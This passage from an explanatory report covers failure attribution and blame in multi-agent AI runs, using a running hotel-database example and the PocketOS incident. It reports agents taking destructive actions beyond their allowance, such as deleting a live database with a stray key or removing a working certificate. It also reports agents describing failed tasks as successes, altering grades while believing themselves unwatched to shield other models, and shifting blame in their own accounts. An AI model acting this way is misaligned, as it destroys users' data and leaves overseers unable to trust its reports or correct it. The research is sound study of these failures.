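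These rates are low for a single summary, but a long run can contain many summaries. If each has a probability *p* of containing such an error, and the errors are independent, the chance that at least one of *n* summaries contains an error is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With *p* at 2% and ten summaries, that is about 18%. Real errors are unlikely to be independent, because each summary draws on the one before.

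### Investigating without AI

METR responds to concerns about its analysts by saying that a similar investigation without AI would have been "completely infeasible" in the time available, which was six days for three people. A rough calculation supports this. A million tokens is about 750,000 words, which takes around 50 hours to read at 250 words a minute. If the 1,300 transcripts had averaged only a million tokens each, reading them once would have taken 65,000 hours, or more than 30 years of full-time work, and most were much longer than that average.

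The calculation justifies using AI to search the record, but it gives no reason to trust the AI's judgment about what its findings mean, and METR does not claim that it does. The investigators say they are less confident in their understanding of this attack than of simpler incidents that people can investigate by hand. With more time, they could have checked more of the analysis, though they could never have read it all.

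The hotel run has only 20 steps, so the engineer can ask Model B which ones matter and then read all 20, including any that Model B left out.

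## Locating the fault: which agent and which step

Even after reading all 20 steps of the hotel run, the engineer may not know which step to blame, because the planner left out a word, the coder guessed, and the checker approved the result. Failure attribution is the task of naming the agent and the step that caused a failed run. Researchers can score the answer because it consists of an agent and a step number, and since 2025 they have been measuring how often models get it right.

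### The decisive error

A failed run usually contains several mistakes, many of them harmless. The one to find is the decisive error, a step whose correction would have turned the failed run into a success. Liao, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, write a transcript of L steps as

τ = (x₁, x₂, …, x_L), with xᵢ = (aᵢ, uᵢ)

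where aᵢ is the agent that acts at step i and uᵢ is what it does there. The outcome Z(τ) is 1 if the run fails and 0 if it succeeds.

The counterfactual test keeps everything before step i, replaces the action at step i with a correct one, and lets the run continue from there. If τ̃ᵢ is the new run, then step i is a decisive error when Z(τ̃ᵢ) = 0. Several steps may pass this test, so by convention the answer is the earliest of them, together with its agent:

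i* = min { i : Z(τ̃ᵢ) = 0 }, and a* is the agent that acts at step i*

In the hotel run, suppose the planner takes steps 1–3 and 20, the coder takes steps 4–15, and the checker takes steps 16–19. The run succeeds if the test copy is empty and the live reservations are intact. Correcting the checker's approval at step 17 would not save the reservations, because they were deleted at step 14. Correcting the delete command at step 14 would save them, but so would an earlier correction at step 11, where the coder guessed the address instead of checking it.

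The planner's omission at step 3 is the difficult step to judge. If the planner had written "empty the test bookings database", the coder might have checked which database it was connected to, in which case the fault lies with the planner at step 3. The coder might also have made the same guess anyway, and then the fault lies with the coder at step 11. The transcript doesn't show which would have happened.

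Someone applying the definition also has to decide what counts as an error. A warning from the planner at step 1 to check every address might have saved the run too, but leaving it out is not obviously a mistake.

*Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a different definition, the earliest step at which no feasible continuation would succeed. In the hotel run this is step 14, because the coder could still have checked the address at step 12 or 13. Two investigators who agree on every fact could therefore name different steps, and even different agents.

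Chen and colleagues also take each agent's job into account. If one agent invents a fact and a later agent whose job is to catch such errors misses it, they attribute the failure to the later agent. By that rule, if the hotel's checker had reviewed the delete command before it ran and missed the coder's guess, the checker would have been at fault.

### What a guess would score

Researchers report a method's agent accuracy, the share of failed runs in which it names the right agent, and its step accuracy, the share in which it names the exact step. High agent accuracy is much easier to achieve.

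Imagine a large set of runs with the same layout as the hotel run, in which the decisive error is equally likely to fall on any of the 20 steps. Three ways of guessing, none of which involves reading a transcript, would score as follows:

| Guess | Agent accuracy | Step accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Pick an agent at random, then one of its steps | 33% | 5% |
| Pick a step at random and name its agent | 44% | 5% |
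| Always name the coder, with one of its steps at random | 60% | 5% |

The coder takes 12 of the 20 steps, so if every step is equally likely to be the faulty one, always naming the coder is right in 60% of runs. The other two agents take four steps each, so picking a step at random and naming its agent is right in 44% of runs (0.6² + 0.2² + 0.2²). If coders cause more than their share of failures, always naming the coder is right more than 60% of the time. In the hotel run, naming the coder is right if the faulty step is 11 or 14, because the coder took both steps.

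A score for identifying faulty agents means little unless it is compared with the best score possible from a guess made without examining the run. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (Xu and Gao, 2026) examined Aegis, a benchmark that asks a model to name all the faulty agents in a run. On a measure that gives partial credit, blaming every agent scored 49.2% and GPT-4.1 scored 50.0%. When only an exactly correct set counted, blaming every agent scored 1.5% and GPT-4.1 scored 20.7%.

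### Who&When and the scores since

Who&When, from 2025, established the task as a benchmark. It has 184 failed runs on general research and web tasks, in which human experts labelled the responsible agent and the decisive step. In 58 of the runs, people had designed the team of agents by hand, and these runs average about 29 steps. In the other 126, a program had assembled the team, and the average is about 9 steps.

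The benchmark's creators tried three ways of prompting a model: showing it the whole transcript at once, showing it one step at a time, and repeatedly asking which half contained the error. Liao and colleagues compare these with random guessing and with their own method, EMFA:

| Method | Hand-crafted runs: agent / step | Algorithm-generated runs: agent / step |
|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 12.0% / 4.2% | 29.1% / 19.1% |
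| Whole transcript | 48.3% / 5.2% | 59.5% / 15.9% |
| One step at a time | 34.3% / 6.9% | 28.3% / 17.8% |
| Repeated halving | 36.2% / 6.9% | 30.1% / 16.6% |
| EMFA (2026) | 74.1% / 32.8% | 66.7% / 50.0% |

On the shorter runs, all three prompting methods were worse at finding the step than a random guess.

EMFA starts where the failure becomes visible and works backwards, reconstructing which steps used information from which earlier ones. It also looks for loops in which the agents keep trying the same thing without progress. From these it picks at most four candidate errors, and a model judges whether fixing each one would have made the run succeed. The scores in the table come from GPT-4o, a 2024 model, so most of the improvement probably comes from organising the evidence.

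Current models do about as well without such help. Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, simply asked several models for the answer on test sets of only 28 hand-crafted and 63 algorithm-generated runs. On the hand-crafted runs, Claude Opus 5 named the right agent in 23 (82.1%) but the right step in only 10 (35.7%). Opus 4.8 had the best step score on those runs, 39.3%, which is one more run than Opus 5. On the algorithm-generated runs, GPT-5.6 Terra had the best step score, 52.4%.

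More complete records also make it easier to locate the fault. Who&When records each agent's outputs but not its inputs, and Chen and colleagues judge that this makes at least 21% of its cases impossible to attribute reliably. Their own benchmark, TraceElephant, contains 220 failed runs with inputs. A model that could search the complete record identified the agent at fault in 65.9% of cases and the step in 30.3%. With only the agents' outputs, the same method identified the agent in 54% and the step in 17%. In the hotel case, an investigator with only the outputs would see the coder's guess but might not see the planner's wording that the coder was given.

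Early errors are often the hardest to find. In the TraceElephant runs of the Magentic-One system, step accuracy was 8% when the error fell in the first third of the run and 52% when it fell in the last third. Chen and colleagues suggest that a bad plan may show no effect until much later, whereas a late error tends to leave a visible contradiction nearby. *TelemetrySuffBench* (2026) tests whether a record lets a reader distinguish an error's origin from its first visible deviation and its later symptoms. If the hotel failure began with the planner's missing word at step 3, nothing visibly went wrong until the coder deleted the reservations 11 steps later.

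### Planted errors and natural ones

Some 2026 papers report far higher scores. In *ASCon*, Jiang, Ran and colleagues (2026) trained a model that found the agent at fault in 81.0% of runs and the faulty step in 63.3%. In *RecordRoute*, Duan, Li and colleagues (2026) report 90.9% for the exact step. Both tests included errors that researchers had planted.

ASCon's test runs come from TracerTraj, a dataset that *AgenTracer* introduced and labelled by planting faults and replaying runs with corrections. RecordRoute's high score comes from *Who&When Pro*, the 2026 successor to Who&When. Its creators replayed a successful run exactly up to some step, injected one error there and let the run continue. According to *ReCast* (2026), the creators kept only the runs that failed because of the injected error. This produced 12,326 failed runs whose cause is known, an advantage over labels that rest on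 expert opinion.

But planting an error can leave traces that reveal its location. In runs of ALFAgent, one system in the benchmark, Xu and Gao found that the agent's written reasoning stopped at the planted error in 310 of 311 cases. Someone who always picked the last step with any reasoning would be right 99.7% of the time without reading the reasoning. GPT-4.1, which did read the runs, found 58.8% of the errors.

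Xu and Gao then trained two small models on the ALFAgent labels, and both models scored 99.7–100%. When the researchers filled in plausible reasoning after the error, so that the text no longer stopped there, the trained models lost between 31 and 99 percentage points, while GPT-4.1 lost about 4 and Claude Sonnet 5 lost 9. The trained models had learned to depend on where the reasoning stopped, so an engineer who used one on a real incident would have got confident but wrong answers.

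RecordRoute shows a similar pattern. It counts words and short strings of characters in each step and learns which ones accompany the labelled errors. With the task description removed and the content words masked, it still found 86.8% of the errors in *Who&When Pro*, which suggests that much of its success doesn't depend on understanding what went wrong. When Duan and colleagues trained and tested it on the natural failures in TraceElephant, its step accuracy was 27.1%. ASCon scored 18.8% there.

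The mix of planted and natural errors in a benchmark can determine which method looks better. Xu and Gao used the AFTraj benchmark to compare GPT-4.1 with a simple classifier that read the words of one turn at a time. Both scored 50.3% overall, but the classifier scored 65.7% on planted errors and 20.0% on natural ones, while GPT-4.1 scored 48.1% and 54.5%. Errors in real incidents aren't planted, so an operator choosing a method should go by the scores on natural errors.

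### What models encode and what they answer

Zheng and colleagues asked whether models that name the wrong step lack the information or fail to use it. They had seven small open models, of up to about 7 billion parameters, read failed runs from Who&When, and recorded each model's activations at the end of every step. They then trained a probe, a simple classifier that computes one weighted sum of those activations, to tell the decisive step from the others. On new runs, they took the step with the highest score as the probe's answer.

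The probes identified the decisive step more often than the models' own answers did. On the algorithm-generated runs, the probes found 36.5–47.6% of the decisive steps, while the small models' answers found at most 23.8%, however the models were prompted. The contrast was sharpest for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on the long, hand-crafted runs. Shown the whole transcript, it never named the right step, but a probe of its activations found the step in 28.6% of runs. Zheng and colleagues call this difference a "knows-but-won't-say" gap.

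They then tried to close the gap with a technique called grafting. A model's attention heads control which earlier text it draws on as it produces each word. The researchers picked out one group of heads whose attention most often fell on the decisive step, and a second group that contributed most to the step number the model wrote. On each new run, they used the first group's combined attention to choose a step, then pushed the second group's output towards that step's number. The smallest Qwen model's accuracy rose from 23.8% to 38.1% on the algorithm-generated runs. The 7-billion-parameter model improved only from 7.1% to 10.7% on the hand-crafted runs, a gain of one run out of 28.

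"Knows" may be too strong, because a probe learns from labelled examples and may pick up what decisive steps in this benchmark tend to look like rather than a judgment the model has already made. Xu and Gao trained a comparable probe for AFTraj, and it found 77.8% of planted errors but only 30.9% of natural ones, well below GPT-4.1's ordinary answers. Grafting is better evidence because it changes the model's own answer, but it also relies on labelled runs to choose the heads.

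Zheng and colleagues also conclude that larger models are not consistently better at the task, which holds among the small models. But every commercial model they asked, including Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, scored at least 42.9% at identifying the faulty step in the algorithm-generated runs and 25.0% in the hand-crafted ones. When prompted, the small models all scored well below 42.9% on the former and below 25.0% on the latter. Nobody outside the companies can probe the commercial models in the same way, so we don't know whether they have a similar gap.

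### Running the test instead of imagining it

The definition of a decisive error describes an experiment that most methods never run. EMFA has a model judge what a repair would have done, and the experts who labelled Who&When also relied on their judgment. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, object that someone who only reads a finished transcript cannot tell a cause of the failure from something that merely coincided with it. They want investigators to restore the run at the step in question and continue it with only the suspected cause changed, much as Anthropic did with Mythos 5.

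Rerunning the system from suspected steps has helped researchers attribute failures slightly more accurately. When Chen and colleagues let a method do this, its accuracy at identifying the faulty step rose from 30.3% to 33.3%. In both cases the method also had the correct answer to the original task, which an investigator may not have. Without that answer, its accuracy with rerunning was 27.6%.

The reliability of a rerun depends on how completely the original state is restored. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved 24 states of a test environment in which tools sometimes failed at random, then restored each state five times and compared the copies with the original run as it continued. The five copies always agreed with one another, but they differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when they failed 20% of the time. The saved states had left out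 the position in the computer's sequence of random numbers. Once the researchers restored that as well, every copy matched the original run.

That test used no model, and the differences never changed the final result, so the practical harm is unknown. Still, an investigator who compared the copies only with each other would have found that they matched perfectly and missed the problem.

To test the effect of the planner's missing word, the engineer would need to restore the conversation and both databases as they stood at step 3. Otherwise the reservations would already be gone when the rerun began. The engineer would also have to repeat the rerun, because a model can act differently each time. If the reservations survived in six reruns out of ten, the missing word clearly mattered, but the definition allows only success or failure and gives no rule for a mixed result.

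### When more than one answer is right

People often disagree about the decisive step too. In *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems*, Kim and colleagues (2026) had three experts independently label every step of 289 failed runs. In up to about 60% of cases, the experts disagreed about which steps caused the failure. In one example, an analyst who expected the agents to start with a web search blamed a different step from an analyst who thought it was acceptable to start by writing code.

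In and colleagues argue that models look worse than they are because benchmarks accept only one answer. Several answers sampled from a model covered much of the range of expert opinion. Accepting only one answer explains some of the low scores, since even a good investigator would often miss a label on which experts disagree. It can't explain all of them, because some of the 2025 methods did worse than chance. The instructions given to the experts also matter. In and colleagues deliberately didn't tell their experts what a correct run should look like, but Chen and colleagues gave theirs a definition. Before they discussed the difficult cases, agreement among Chen's experts was 0.64 for steps and 0.72 for agents, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

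Even a precise definition of a decisive error doesn't always identify one. Suppose the coder deletes the live reservations at step 14, and the checker, tidying up at step 18, runs its own command that would also have deleted them. If only step 14 were corrected, the checker would still delete the reservations at step 18, and if only step 18 were corrected, they would already be gone. Neither step is therefore a decisive error, and there is no earliest one to report, although each agent did enough to destroy the data.

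Philosophers call this overdetermination, and it has long been a problem for attempts to define a cause as something without which the effect would not have happened. Under the definition that Chen and colleagues use, the fault lies with the coder and not the checker, because failure becomes inevitable at step 14, before the checker issues its equally destructive command. An engineer who therefore fixed only the coder and ran the job again would lose the reservations at step 18.

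The remedy is to correct steps together as well as one at a time. Correcting steps 14 and 18 in the same rerun saves the reservations, so the pair is decisive even though neither step is decisive alone. With 20 steps there are 190 pairs to try, which is manageable, but with 1,000 steps there are almost 500,000. *Who&When Pro* avoids the problem because each of its failures is a successful run with one error planted in it, so removing that error is known to fix the run. High scores on it therefore don't show that a method can handle two independent faults.

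### A cause before step 1

The hotel engineer gave the agents a credential for both databases before the run began. If the credential had covered only the test copy, the coder's command at step 14 would have failed with an error and the live reservations would have survived, whatever the coder believed. The credential passes the counterfactual test more clearly than the planner's missing word does.

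But the answer to a failure attribution problem is an agent and a step. The agent must be the planner, the coder or the checker, and the step must be between 1 and 20. The engineer is not on the list, so no method can name the engineer. The answer "the coder, step 11" would even receive full marks, because the people who wrote the labels had to choose from the same list.

What happened before a run can greatly affect whether it succeeds. Pakhomov and Nijkamp describe the ChainSWE experiment, in which programming agents tried to fix a series of bugs in the same software. The agents fixed 58.9% of the bugs when the researchers reset the code to a correct state before each repair, but 36.5% when each repair started from the code that earlier repairs had left. An investigator who looked only at the later runs would have blamed agents for damage they had inherited. The survey *Towards Risk-free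 AI Agent Deployment* (2026) reports, based on a study of more than 1,600 runs, that poor coordination and flaws in a system's design do as much harm as the errors of individual models.

One solution is a longer list of possible causes. *Testing Agentic Service Systems* (2026) proposes nine, including the agent, its authority, its environment and governance, and lets a reviewer name one primary cause and several contributing ones. The hotel engineer could then record both the coder's guess and the broad credential. *AgentAudit* (2026) can also report several causes, but its list would not be enough here because it leaves out excessive permissions. Its causes are mostly parts of the agent, such as its planning, memory and choice of tools, or attacks on it.

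Letting a model blame something other than the agents creates a risk that it will do so too often. The system in *Verifying the Verifiers* decides whether an agent failed at a programming task or the task itself was defective. Its best version, which used GPT-5.2 Codex and could run code to check, agreed with people almost as well as people agreed with each other (0.83 against 0.93, where 1 is perfect). Weaker models tended to blame the task for the agent's failures. An operator who adds "the operator" to the list should therefore test whether the model chooses it too often.

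### What a correct attribution settles

If "the coder, step 11" is correct, checking the address at that step would have saved the reservations, even if nothing else had changed. The engineer can use this to fix the system by telling the coder to confirm which database it is connected to before deleting anything.

The coder may not have acted badly, even if its step was decisive. Suppose an earlier employee had mislabelled the live address as "test" in the settings file. Checking the address against another source would still have prevented the failure, so the coder's step might still be decisive, but the coder would have had a good reason for its mistake. Finding the decisive step also doesn't clear the engineer, who chose the credential, or the other agents. The planner or the checker may have made serious errors that happened not to affect the outcome this time.

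Many labels also have judgments about duty built into them. When several repairs could have rescued a run, EMFA uses rules about responsibility to choose between them, for instance when one agent wrote a bad plan and another carried it out. Chen and colleagues blame a checker for a missed error because checking was its job. Such labels partly reflect the rules that produced them, so they are not neutral evidence of who was responsible.

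## Blame-shifting: error, bias and deceit

In the hotel run, the planner left out the word "test" and the coder guessed which database it was connected to. Suppose the coder later reports, "The planner's instructions led us to empty the wrong database." That may be true, but it leaves out the coder's guess, so the coder looks better than it should. This is blame-shifting, an account that benefits some party by moving responsibility away from where the record puts it. The engineer benefits too, because the report doesn't mention the credential.

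The definition concerns the effect of an account and leaves open how it came about. Four quite different causes could produce the coder's sentence:

| Cause | In the hotel case | Evidence for it |
|---|---|---|
| Honest mistake | Compaction removed the guess at step 11, so the coder knew only the planner's wording | The coder corrects itself when shown step 11, and its other errors hurt it as often as they help it |
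| Systematic bias | The model tends to blame its instructions for failures it regards as its own | Over many runs, the blame moves when only the label of who acted changes |
| Deliberate distortion by the model | The coder had the guess in its context and left it out to look better | Reasoning that plans the omission, altered records, or different accounts for different audiences |
| A person's use of the account | The engineer asked for several versions and sent the hotels the one without the credential | The prompts, the discarded drafts and the edits |

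The causes can also combine. An engineer could choose a biased account in good faith, or knowingly pass on a model's honest mistake.

### When a false report is a lie

Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?*, define deception without reference to intent. Let τ be the transcript, R the final report and g the user's goal. A function Φ gives 1 if the task succeeded, judging by the transcript or by the report, and 0 if it failed. Deception occurs when

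Φ(R, g) > Φ(τ, g)

which means that the report describes a success and the transcript shows a failure. They gave 11 models 200 tasks with obstacles such as broken tools and missing files. When the tool for reading a file was broken, Kimi-K2 gave an answer without reporting the problem in 97.5% of tasks. GPT-4.1 did best, at 27.5%.

An investigator can apply this definition without guessing a model's intent, but it also catches honest mistakes. The hotel planner would count as deceptive for reporting that the job was done, even though it was repeating what it had read after the checker passed the work. *DecepEval* (2026) also requires the false statement to serve the agent's objectives. Its example is an agent that claims to have downloaded a file after the tool has reported that the file doesn't exist. Unlike the planner, that agent had the contrary information in its context. An investigator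 should therefore establish what information the writer had before calling a false report a lie.

Even then, the model may have overlooked the information. The rewritten code history in the AISI incident is stronger evidence of deceit, because an oversight doesn't explain why an agent would remove signs of its own malware.

### Changing only the label

Bias is harder to see than a lie because any one biased account may look reasonable. The cleanest test is to give a narrating model the transcript of a failed run and change only the label of who acted. In some trials the label is the narrator itself, in others another model or a human. If B(τ, label) is the share of the blame that the narrator puts on the actor in transcript τ, then its leniency towards itself is the average, over many transcripts, of

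B(τ, another model) − B(τ, itself)

A misreading of the transcript should affect both terms about equally and so cancel out of the difference. The difference doesn't show which answer is right, and finding that out requires transcripts with known faults. It also can't distinguish bias from deceit, since a model that lied to protect itself would change its answer when the label changed too.

Earlier research mostly tested whether models prefer their own writing. In 2024, Panickssery and colleagues found that models better at recognising their own text also favoured it more. But a model may rate its own answer highly because the answer is good, and later work attributed most of the measured preference to confounds like this. Experiments that hold the text fixed avoid these confounds.

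### Actor and observer

*Taming Actor-Observer Asymmetry in Agents via Dialectical Alignment* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports the experiment closest to a test of blame. Psychologists have long described how people tend to blame their own failures on circumstances and other people's on character. To look for this tendency in models, the researchers had GPT-5.1 write 200 accounts of failures with no clear culprit. Half involved a person and an agent, and half a planner and an agent that carried out its plan. Six models judged each failure twice, once as the agent reflecting on its own work and once as an outside auditor. Each time, they had to choose between a fault in the agent and an outside cause.

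The table gives results for four of the models. "Excuses itself" means that the model blamed circumstances when it was the actor and blamed the agent when it was the observer. "Reverse" means the opposite.

| Model | Working with a person: excuses itself / reverse | Working with another agent: excuses itself / reverse |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 5% / 1% | 23% / 3% |
| GPT-5 | 22% / 1% | 23% / 10% |
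| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 13% / 2% | 31% / 8% |
| Qwen3-4B | 29% / 4% | 29% / 3% |

All six models made self-excusing changes more often than the reverse, by 4 to 26 percentage points. If the models were merely inconsistent, the two rates would be about equal.

GPT-5.1 blamed the agent from both viewpoints in 94 of the 100 cases involving a person, so its 5% doesn't show that it was fair. It almost never blamed the user's vague request or any other outside cause, though the cases had been written to allow for one. A narrator with this habit would benefit the hotel engineer, because it would leave out the credential and still pass a test for leniency towards itself.

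Besides the label, the test also changed the task slightly, because telling a model to audit invites it to look for faults. Li and colleagues then trained a small model to argue for both viewpoints before deciding. On financial questions where the true cause was known, it excused itself in 5.4% of cases, compared with 13.5–24.8% for three larger models without the training. It named the right cause in 71.2% of cases, while the best of the three larger models did so in 54.9%.

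### Leniency towards its own actions

Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, asked ten models to rate how risky or correct an action was. The action appeared either in a user's message for review or in the model's own earlier turn, as something it had just done. Models tended to rate the same action as safer and more correct when it appeared in their own turn. In one setting, they were five times as likely to approve code that had followed malicious instructions planted in a project. Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated a leak of confidential documents 9 or 10 out of 10 for risk when it appeared in a user's message, and 0 when it appeared as the model's own act. Large changes in the other direction were five to ten times rarer.

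In a test on software repairs, the bias mainly led models to overrate broken code, which is where an operator most needs a reliable judge. The test measured how well the ratings separated working code from broken code, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The score fell from 0.99 when the model rated its code in a fresh context to 0.89 when it rated the code in the same turn in which it wrote it.

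Just telling a model "you wrote this" made little difference, as average ratings under different stated authors typically differed by no more than half a point on the ten-point scale. The effect was strongest when the model had produced the action itself, and it often vanished when another model had. A developer who tests a monitor on other models' transcripts could therefore miss the problem.

Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, seem to contradict this in finding that a stated label does matter. Ten models each rated sets of story ideas, described either as "your own selection" or as the work of "another language model". The "own" label raised scores by an average of 0.43 points on a seven-point scale, regardless of who had made the selection, and the effect had the same direction in all ten models. Without labels, the models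 showed no reliable preference for their own selections once the researchers accounted for quality and how harshly each model judged.

The two results conflict less than they seem to. A shift of 0.43 on a seven-point scale is about the size of the differences that Khullar and colleagues dismissed as small compared with much larger effects. Chae and colleagues also tested matters of taste, on which a judge has little besides the label to rely on. When they repeated the experiment with research proposals, the "own" label raised overall scores by only about 0.2 on a ten-point scale and slightly lowered feasibility scores.

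The label should also avoid brand names. Saraf, Rezvani Boroujeni and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations*, had three models rate blog posts under true and false names. The name "Claude" raised scores and "Gemini" lowered them, regardless of which model had written the post. A test using these names would make Claude appear biased towards itself and Gemini against itself, though both may only be responding to reputation.

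People are not obviously better judges than language models. *Label Over Logic?* (2026) found that labels naming a comment's source biased people's judgments of faulty arguments more than they biased language models' judgments. In *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?* (2026), people working in pairs took more credit for successes than blame for failures, and agents running on Llama 3.3 70B did so less strongly. The agents also used less of the rating scale, which may explain some of the difference.

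None of these rating experiments asked a model to divide the blame for a long agent run. Their most useful lesson for an investigator is to move the transcript into a fresh context before asking for a judgment. In the hotel case, Model B inherits a conversation in which the deletion appears as the assistant's own work. This could make Model B more lenient, though probably less than Model A would be, since Model A issued the command.

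### A bias that was really a mistake

An account can favour its writer for innocent reasons. Arslan (2026), in *Audit Without Verification*, built a simulated supply chain in which six agents each handled one step and filed a report. He planted a defect at a known step and recorded which step the agents blamed. When every agent worked for a different company, agents running on GPT-4.1 mini named the right step in 37.2% of cases if the defect started at another company, but in only 6.1% if it started at their own.

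The agents were making a mistake that happened to suit them, although it looks like a clear case of protecting their employer. The agent at the faulty step saw the defect in the material it received, so it naturally suspected an agent earlier in the chain. Arslan checked this by putting all six agents in a single company, where they had no rival to blame. Accuracy still depended on where the defect started, and at matching positions it was nearly the same with one company as with three (97.7% and 97.6% at one position, 16.4% and 17.3% at another).

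An innocent mistake can still harm whoever gets the blame, especially when a second model repeats it. Arslan had another model act as auditor and decide where each defect began. When none of the GPT agents had named the right step, the auditor found it in 60.3% of cases using the original documents but in only 4.1% using the agents' reports. Each report that raised an alarm included a line giving the suspected origin, and deleting only that line raised the auditor's accuracy to 45.2%. The same deletion raised the accuracy of GPT-5, a stronger auditor, from 5.0% to 28.1%.

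Deleting the line lowered the auditor's accuracy from 70.5% to 55.7% when the agents had suspected the right step. An investigator could get the benefits of both deleting and keeping it by asking the auditor to judge from the observations first, then revealing the agents' suspicions. Arslan's agents were not trying to deceive anyone, but an agent that was would need to falsify very little, since a wrong name in one field was usually enough to mislead the auditor.

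### Favour towards other models

A narrating model with nothing of its own to hide might still protect the model it describes. *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* reports that all eight models tested disobeyed their instructions in order to keep another model from being shut down, although nobody had asked them to protect it. According to Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026), a model asked to grade another sometimes pretended to grade accurately when it thought people were watching, then altered the scores when it thought they were not. This is evidence of deliberate distortion, because an ordinary bias wouldn't depend on whether the model thought it was being watched.

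Models don't necessarily side with each other just because they are all AIs. *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group* (2026) placed agents from 18 models in small societies with arbitrary group names. The name alone had little effect once agents lost points by favouring their group. Agents favoured their own group when they had seen its members favour each other, but an individual's record could override this.

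A long transcript full of agents helping one another can provide that kind of experience, which may be one reason some analysts in the Hugging Face investigation excused the agents' deceit. Neither experiment on favouritism had a model write an account of an incident, so this explanation is untested.

### Confessing to someone else's mistake

A model can also misplace blame by taking too much of it. Apologizing too much doesn't benefit the model, but it may protect whoever caused the problem. Wu and colleagues found a less obvious form of this, in which agents presented a user's bad advice as their own idea.

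Mao, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *You're Right, Let Me Fix It*, tested how agents respond to false accusations. Each of their 365 tasks began with work that was verifiably correct. A message or document then blamed that work for a later problem. The files contained evidence supporting the work, but the facts that would have settled the matter were on systems the agent could not reach. The right response was to leave the work alone and ask for more information.

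These are the results for five of the 14 models, all running in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent:

| Model | Accepted at least part of the false blame | Damaged the correct work |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 3.5% | 12.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 8.7% | 19.7% |
| Grok 4.5 | 29.0% | 27.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 41.0% | 48.2% |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 68.7% | 60.0% |

In one task, a manager blamed a website's security certificate for an error. GPT-5.6 Sol recognised that no replacement was available and that removing the certificate would take the secure site offline, but removed it anyway. An investigator who arrived afterwards would find an apology and a broken site, and could easily take the broken site as proof of what the apology said.

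The ten models that did best overall confessed more readily when accused over work they had just finished and checked than over work they had inherited. This seems to conflict with the leniency that Khullar and colleagues found, but their models answered a neutral request for a rating, while these faced an accusation. A model may defend its work until someone blames it, then accept the blame too easily.

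The researchers told two of the models that they must have new, checkable evidence before undoing verified work, which cut the severity of false confessions by about 57%. Another model scored the confessions and agreed with human experts in 85% of the cases they checked, so small differences between models mean little. But the range across models, from 3.5% to 68.7%, is much too wide for scoring errors to explain. A confession from one model can therefore be much stronger evidence than the same confession from another.

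### The PocketOS deletion

On April 24, 2026, the coding agent Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company that makes booking software for car rental businesses. The founder, Jer Crane, gave a detailed account the next day in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*.

The agent had been working in a test environment when a credential didn't match. It decided to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's data. It searched for a key and found one in an unrelated file. Crane had created that key to manage web addresses, but it could also delete volumes. Railway's system carried out the command without a confirmation step, and the deletion took nine seconds. Railway kept the volume's backups inside the same volume, so they were deleted too, and the most recent copy PocketOS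 could restore was three months old. The next morning, customers arrived to collect cars from businesses that had no record of their bookings.

Crane asked the agent why it had made the deletion. The agent quoted a rule against guessing and admitted that it had guessed that only the test environment would be affected. It said it had not checked the volume or read Railway's documentation, and that nobody had asked it to delete anything. It concluded, "I violated every principle I was given."

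Crane called this "the agent on the record, in writing" and cited it as evidence against Cursor, which had advertised safeguards against destructive commands. He was harder on Railway, objecting to the missing confirmation, the backups stored with the original data and the keys that could not be limited to one purpose. He also complained that the company was encouraging customers to connect AI agents to this system and, after more than 30 hours, still couldn't say whether the data was recoverable.

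Railway recovered the data, apparently in full, as Tom's Hardware reported in *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database*. On Railway's blog, Mahmoud Abdelwahab explained that the agent had used an old route into the system that deleted volumes immediately, while the company's dashboard allowed 48 hours to undo a deletion. Railway has since added the 48-hour delay to the old route. The change supports Crane's complaint that one command should not have been able to do so much damage.

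Critics thought Crane had left out his company's part in the loss. Freedom of the Press Foundation's *Wipe your own code now with agentic AI* attributed the loss partly to the decision to give an agent access to the live system. Others asked why a company that depended on its database had no recent backup elsewhere. Crane's original post had already addressed part of this criticism. He wrote that Railway had not warned him how much the key could do, and that he would never have stored it had he known. But he also quoted Railway's documentation, which stated that wiping a volume deletes its backups.

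### What the confession added

Crane did not need the agent's confession to establish most of the facts in it. The command was in the log, the rules were in the agent's instructions, and the tool calls would show whether it had opened Railway's documentation. Only the agent's claim that it had expected the deletion to affect just the test environment went beyond these records. If that is true, the agent misjudged the reach of the command and did not knowingly destroy live data. The claim is a useful lead, but the agent may have inferred it afterwards from the same transcript, and Crane describes no test of it.

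The confession also overstated the case, and its claim that the agent broke "every principle" obscures a gap in the rules. One of the rules it cited forbids destructive *git* commands, which alter a project's code history, and deleting a volume through Railway is not a git command. The deletion plainly went against the spirit of the rule, but a careful investigator would have noted that no quoted rule covered it exactly, so that someone could fix the gap.

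The confession did not cover how the key came to be in the file, why it was so powerful, or where the backups were. Those facts involve Railway and PocketOS, and they explain why a bad guess became a disaster. Gizmodo's *Claude-Powered Agent Apparently Deletes Company Database, Debases Itself Further in Confession* asked why anyone would expect the chatbot to divide the blame accurately, and its writer added that such a forceful confession would make him suspect the mistake was his own.

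Crane devoted more of his post to Railway than to the agent, so it would be unfair to say that he hid behind the agent. He summed up the incident as "a Cursor failure, a Railway failure, and a backup-architecture failure", which leaves out his own company unless he meant the backups to include it. The post alone can't show whether he was using the AI's account to shift blame or was an angry customer who sincerely believed that two suppliers had let him down.

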